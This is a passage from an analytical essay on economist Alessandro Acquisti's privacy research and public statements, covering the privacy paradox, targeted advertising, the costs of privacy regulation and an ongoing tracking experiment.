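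There is good evidence for this view. Cofone describes a field experiment in which Alastair Beresford and colleagues let people buy from either of two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive data. Shoppers mostly chose the cheaper store. When the prices were equal, they showed no preference, although they could have protected their data at no extra cost. In an earlier study by Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost as many agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card.

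The IAPP commentary is more cautious. It defends giving up privacy only when the choice is informed, so it makes transparency the main task for businesses.

The experiments on steering are good evidence against the claim that disclosure reveals what people want. The 15-second delay offered the students no free service and did not change who would read their answers, so it should not have altered a stable judgment about the drawbacks and benefits of disclosure. The prices people put on privacy are unstable too. Cofone cites an experiment by Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein in which people demanded more than five times as much money to make their information public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is typically about three. In a survey by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid advertising based on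 their behavior, and most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. An economist could therefore conclude that privacy is nearly worthless or that it is valuable, depending on which question they asked.

But none of this shows that people disclose too much. Perhaps the mention of faculty needlessly frightened the students who answered at once, and those who waited gave the answers they were comfortable with. In *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (2015), Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein describe people as uncertain about the consequences of their choices and about their own preferences. They also say that people's concern about privacy depends on context and can be manipulated. If they are right, neither Cato nor Acquisti can infer people's true preferences from what they disclose or withhold.

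Daniel Solove, the law professor who wrote about inference, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that researchers have compared two different things. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while experiments test whether they will give a particular fact to a particular recipient. Somebody can care a great deal about privacy and still give a supermarket their address.

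Cofone accepts that people's privacy choices may look inconsistent, but disputes the usual explanation and argues that uncertainty about harm can lead a perfectly rational person to make the same choices. Many economists, including Acquisti in his early work, have attributed the privacy paradox partly to temptation, in which people give too much weight to a free app they can have now and too little to any later harm.

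In a simplified version of his example, someone offers a choice between $100 now and $150 in a year, but has a 50% chance of going bankrupt within the first three months and no risk after that. The later payment is worth $75 on average, so it makes sense to take the $100. If both payments are delayed by three months, both carry the bankruptcy risk. They are then worth $50 and $75 on average, so it makes sense to wait for the larger one. An observer who didn't know about the risk would think the person choosing was impatient about the present and patient about the future, which is the usual sign of temptation.

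To tell the explanations apart, Cofone ran an online experiment that put a price on commitment and on flexibility. People who know they will give in to temptation should want to commit in advance, while people who are unsure of the risks should want to be able to change their minds. Participants favored flexibility, and he concludes that uncertainty is the main cause. He therefore recommends clearer information about what companies do with data and a right to have that data erased later.

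The test is clever, but a lack of interest in commitment does not rule out temptation, because people who don't foresee their own weakness won't try to guard against it. Uncertainty also doesn't explain the 15-second result very well, since the students who waited had the same information as those who did not and knew just as much about who would read their answers. Better information would not have helped them unless it had arrived at the right moment. A right to erase their answers might have helped if nobody had read them yet.

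Defending the Cato view would require showing that disclosure follows what people actually stand to gain and lose, and changes little when only the timing or framing changes. The IAPP's version requires evidence that people understand the trade when they make it, and a signature on a policy doesn't show that. Acquisti would need to show that people steered by a company end up worse off by their own standards, for example because they regret the disclosure once they learn what happened to their data, and that this happens on real websites as well as in surveys of students. Researchers could test Solove's view by checking whether attitudes predict behavior when both concern the same fact, recipient and use. The most useful support for Cofone's explanation would come from an experiment that reduced people's uncertainty about a specific harm, then checked whether they disclosed less when the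 harm turned out to be serious and more when it did not.

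## What Acquisti has said in public since the talk

Acquisti still describes the problem much as he did in 2013, but his view of who should fix it has changed considerably. In the talk, he told individuals that they already had the tools to fix it. He has since argued that people cannot secure their privacy on their own, that governments must guarantee a minimum level of privacy, and that economists may have overstated the cost of such protection. He held parts of this position before the talk.

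### Senators, reporters and the "fight"

In July 2012 Acquisti told the Senate subcommittee that he saw "no obvious silver bullet" that would preserve the benefits of face recognition without its more worrying uses. He listed measures worth investigating:

- privacy-enhancing technologies built into face recognition itself
- moratoriums on particular applications
- a duty to get explicit consent before tracking or matching a face in public
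- "do-not-recognize-me" mechanisms
- laws that place obligations on anyone who uses the technology to collect personal information

He did not rank these or endorse any of them, and he told the senators that finding the solution was their job and that it was harder than his.

He was firmer about self-regulation, which he thought unlikely to work. He expected companies to compete fiercely for large collections of named faces, at the expense of users' privacy, because a face is hard to change, can be captured from a distance, and links a person in the street to their online profile. He also pointed to Facebook's habit of taking "two steps forward, one step backward" by launching an intrusive feature, withdrawing it after complaints and trying again later. His examples all came from one company and from research he had not finished. Still, Facebook's later history fits the pattern. It shut down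 face recognition in photos in 2021, and by 2026 its parent company was planning the technology for glasses.

In March 2013 he sounded more detached. "My role is not telling people what to do," he told The New York Times in a profile that NDTV republished. Asked whether people should worry, he said he didn't know, and he wouldn't say whether Facebook users should lie about their birthdays. But he also complained that transparency and control had become "empty words" used to push responsibility onto users for problems others create, which is a view about who should act. The Cato Institute objected to the line that people don't always act in their own best interest, but that line was the reporter's summary of his research, not a quotation.

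Acquisti was also more careful than his interviewer on the CBS program "60 Minutes" in May 2013. When Stahl (2013), in *A Face in the Crowd*, suggested that there was "absolutely no place to hide", he answered only that those places were shrinking. The broadcast said he had obtained some students' Social Security numbers, but his team had predicted only the first five digits.

A month later, at TEDGlobal, Acquisti called for a "fight." This was more partisan than anything he had told the Times, though he still prescribed very little. He compared existing policy to a knife in a gunfight but left out the legal options he had given the senators.

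### From "a few clicks away" to regulation

Acquisti added little about remedies in the next few years. NPR, the American public radio network, featured the talk in its TED Radio Hour in January 2014. The summary in NPR's *Does More Convenience Mean Less Privacy?* (2021) describes his older experiments and mentions "how easy it can be" to find someone's Social Security number, which again overstates the result. In a later interview with The Irish Times, he mentioned the regional pattern in the hiring experiment, which he had left out of the talk, but he referred to non-Christian candidates in general rather than Muslim ones.

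Acquisti broke most clearly with the talk in 2019, in the Atlanta Fed's *Speaking Publicly on Privacy*, a podcast conversation with the bank's president, Raphael Bostic. Much of it was about information asymmetry, when one side of a deal knows more than the other. Acquisti said that even he, an expert, usually could not tell where his data ended up. Businesses have a similar problem, because advertisers don't know how many of their ads are seen only by bots, and publishers don't know how much of the advertisers' money intermediaries keep.

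Acquisti used shopping to explain why people may want to reveal some facts and hide others. A customer who tells a shop what she likes spends less time searching. If the shop also learns the highest price she would pay, it can charge her that price. Her interests match the shop's on the first fact but conflict on the second, so she is better off choosing what to reveal than having to reveal everything or nothing.

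When Bostic asked for practical tips, Acquisti mentioned encryption and private messaging, then said he was not sure he would advise people to use all these tools. Each new defense leads to a new way of tracking, and he doubted that consumers could keep up or should have to. He preferred to rebuild the infrastructure or change policy, but admitted he did not know precisely what form that should take. He also did not know who would lose out if privacy-enhancing technologies became widespread, a question he had covered in half a sentence in the talk. Consumers might see less relevant advertising, medical researchers might have poorer data, or companies might simply earn less.

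Acquisti makes his fullest case against relying on individuals in "Secrets and Likes", a 2020 article that he, Brandimarte and Loewenstein condensed in *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It* (2021). They begin by arguing that people do care about privacy. In a 2013 survey, 86% of American adults said they had taken steps to remove or hide their traces online. By 2007, 72% of Americans had joined the national Do Not Call Registry. Among members of Carnegie Mellon's Facebook network, the share who showed their birth date publicly fell from 86% in 2005 to 22% in 2009.

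Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. The survey relies on people's own accounts, and the call list mainly spares them a nuisance. The Facebook users were mostly students, who may have become more cautious as they approached the job market, as the Times profile pointed out. The article also cites Acquisti's experiment with John and Loewenstein on the price of privacy. More than half of the people offered an anonymous $10 gift card refused to swap it for a $12 card that would reveal their purchases. But according to the account NDTV carried, about 90% of those who started with the $12 card kept it.

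The second half of the argument, that such efforts often fail, is more convincing. In late 2009 and early 2010, Facebook changed its interface and exposed information that many of the Carnegie Mellon users had hidden. Protection also gets much harder as people try to hide more. Anyone can keep a Social Security number off a profile page, but a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address from websites, takes money and some skill, and hiding most of one's traces is nearly impossible. People also give up more by leaving a social network when all their friends use it.

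Acquisti and colleagues then consider the alternatives to regulation. Nudges, small design changes that make careful choices easier, leave companies in charge of the design. Letting people sell their data depends on their being able to price it, and may turn privacy into a luxury for the rich. Many people don't know about privacy-enhancing technologies or don't trust them, and the tools take time and effort to use. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that none of these alternatives is likely to work as intended without comprehensive regulation that guarantees a baseline of protection.

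It doesn't define that baseline, though. Acquisti and his co-authors also concede that nobody can add up the costs of lost privacy, which range from wasted time to identity theft and possibly a manipulated election. If so, nobody can calculate how much privacy a law should guarantee either. Their case for regulation therefore rests partly on values such as freedom and dignity, which they call economic "dark matter" because economists know they are there but cannot measure them. In the abstract of "Secrets and Likes", they add that powerful interests often oppose adequate intervention.

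In 2022 Acquisti, Brandimarte and Jeff Hancock published an essay in *Science*, "How Privacy's Past May Shape Its Future". They describe privacy as the selective opening and closing of the self to others, a drive that seems to exist in every culture but takes different forms. They suggest that its evolutionary roots may explain both why it is universal and why it varies, and may offer lessons for managing privacy online. Acquisti had already told the Atlanta Fed that this universality made him "absolutely optimistic", because people would always find ways to meet a permanent need. That conclusion doesn't follow, since universal needs can go unmet, as the need for food does when people starve.

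### What privacy protection costs

Acquisti moved from Carnegie Mellon to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in July 2025 and leads a research group there on data, markets and privacy. In an October 2025 interview with Krass (2025), for *Research Group Probes the Challenges of Digital Privacy*, he said the conventional wisdom among economists is that privacy protection reduces the supply of data, creates friction and makes the economy less efficient. On this view, advertisers who know less about people waste more money on those who will never buy. They then pay less for each ad, so websites that depend on advertising have less to spend on free content.

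Economists who hold this view have evidence for it. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, held a workshop on the benefits and harms of consumer data. According to LaMontagne's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising*, Nils Wernerfelt of Northwestern University presented data there on Apple's 2021 rule that apps must ask before tracking people. The rule raised the median advertiser's cost of winning a customer by 37%, and he argued that this burden falls hardest on small businesses. LaMontagne, writing for the MIT initiative to which Acquisti's group belongs, objects that the advertisers in the data depended unusually heavily on Facebook. According to Wiley Connect's *FTC Examines Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, one panel at the workshop also broadly agreed that the use of data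 increases competition and publishers' revenue and can make products cheaper.

Shakin reports in *The Power of Data* that Acquisti told an MIT alumni audience in 2026 that anyone looking for economic harm from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, will find it, but that he suspects most of it is short-term. He and his co-authors compared news and media websites in the EU and the US over a longer period and found no negative effect on the quantity or quality of free content. He also reported no long-term harm to the supply of good free apps from Apple's rule.

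This is good evidence against predictions that privacy rules would destroy the free internet, though smaller effects may have gone unnoticed. It doesn't refute Wernerfelt, because the two studies measured different things, and readers can keep their free news even if small shops pay more to find customers.

His other objection is about who gets the money. In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) reviewed research on ads targeted by people's online behavior. They found that these ads had clearly enriched data intermediaries, the companies that collect the data and broker the ads, but that few studies had measured what merchants, publishers and consumers gain. "Secrets and Likes" reports mixed findings for publishers. One study estimated that each consumer who opts out of targeting costs publishers and ad exchanges about $8.50, while 45% of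 publishing executives in a 2019 poll said targeting had brought them no notable benefit.

Acquisti put this more strongly in a comment for the Boston radio station WBUR, which MIT News quotes. He said there was "little robust empirical evidence" that anyone except the intermediaries benefits. He describes a gap in the research fairly, but merchants and consumers may still benefit in ways that nobody has measured well.

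Acquisti has some direct evidence that targeted ads harm consumers. In two experiments, he and his colleagues compared products in targeted ads with those the same people could find through an ordinary search. The advertised products tended to cost more and to come from worse vendors, about one in five of whom had an F rating. This contradicts the industry's claim that targeting finds people better deals. How much consumers lose depends on how many of them would otherwise have searched. Shakin ends her account with her own advice to think twice before clicking on such ads, which is close to the kind of advice Acquisti had hesitated to give in 2019.

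He has also become more cautious about privacy-enhancing technologies. In the talk, he said that they let people enjoy "the benefits of big data while protecting privacy". In 2025 he told Krass that he wanted to find out how much they reduce the quality of the analysis. With differential privacy, one of the tools he named, the loss depends partly on the size of the group. The method adds random noise to a statistic to hide whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, a standard version adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average. That hardly matters in a count of 100,000 patients, but it can make a count of 20 people with a rare disease useless.

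The FTC's leaders may not share Acquisti's conclusions. Seven years before the workshop, he had described notice and consent as "broken". According to Wiley Connect, Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said at the end of the workshop that the agency should support consumer choice within a notice-and-consent framework, and he called earlier efforts to impose further limits on data collection misguided.

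### The field experiment on tracking and advertising

In May 2025, Acquisti began an experiment to measure what consumers gain or lose from online tracking. Cheyre, Jiang and colleagues had described the design in 2024 in *An Experimental Infrastructure to Investigate the Impact of Online Tracking*, and Acquisti and Cheyre (2025) registered the experiment under the same title, with an end date of 8 May 2026. The researchers monitor participants' browsing, with their consent, and randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first group browses as usual, the second uses software that blocks ads, and the third uses software that blocks tracking, so it still sees ads, but not personalized ones. The researchers can measure the effect of personalization by comparing the first and third groups, and the effect of the remaining ads by comparing the second and third.

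No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, a study registered in late August, seems to use the same data, covering three months per participant. It is about whether ads help people finish their shopping or distract them from it. When they registered it, the researchers had seen only summary statistics and some exploratory analyses.

The closest published result comes from another team. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied 53,083 Facebook users, some of whom had seen no ads in their newsfeeds as part of a nine-year experiment. Users with and without ads placed about the same value on Facebook. This suggests that the ads did not make the service much worse for users, but it doesn't show whether the ads led people to make worse purchases, which is one of the things Acquisti wants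 to know.

His experiment has limits. He told Krass that he hoped to recruit several hundred people per group. With 300 in each, it could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, and effects on spending may well be smaller. People who agree to let researchers watch them browse may also care less about privacy than others. Most importantly, websites and prices don't change when a few hundred people block tracking, whereas a law would change the whole market, so the experiment cannot settle the dispute over regulation.

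### Face recognition and artificial intelligence

In his later interviews, Acquisti says little about face recognition, the technology that made the talk famous. When Bostic brought up doorbell cameras in 2019, Acquisti added that people now had cameras inside their homes too, then turned to how scholars define privacy. "Secrets and Likes" mentions face recognition only as one of many forms of tracking. He doesn't seem to have given a detailed public assessment of the face-search companies that have since made much of his forecast come true.

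There is also little on record from Acquisti about artificial intelligence. He told Krass that language models and privacy were "the main issue today", after cookies, social media and behavioral advertising, but he didn't explain what was new about the problem. He mentioned ChatGPT again when he asked whether free services are fair payment for the data people provide. In 2026 he sat on a panel at a Carnegie Mellon forum on privacy regulation. The Block Center for Technology and Society's *Block Center Tech Policy Forum* lists among the forum's findings a warning that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, will greatly expand data collection and inference. The summary presents this as a shared conclusion of a dozen speakers and doesn't attribute it to any one of them.

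The video interview with Acquisti that Solove posted on 28 October 2026 is almost certainly the same recording he posted on 31 October 2025, because the two have the same title and description. The listed topics are the privacy paradox, the value of personal data, attitudes and behavior, and the impact of laws. They don't include AI.

Acquisti had planned to study the economics of artificial intelligence before he turned to privacy, according to the 2013 Times profile. He appears to have taken no public position since then on how advanced AI will affect jobs or whether people will be able to control it.
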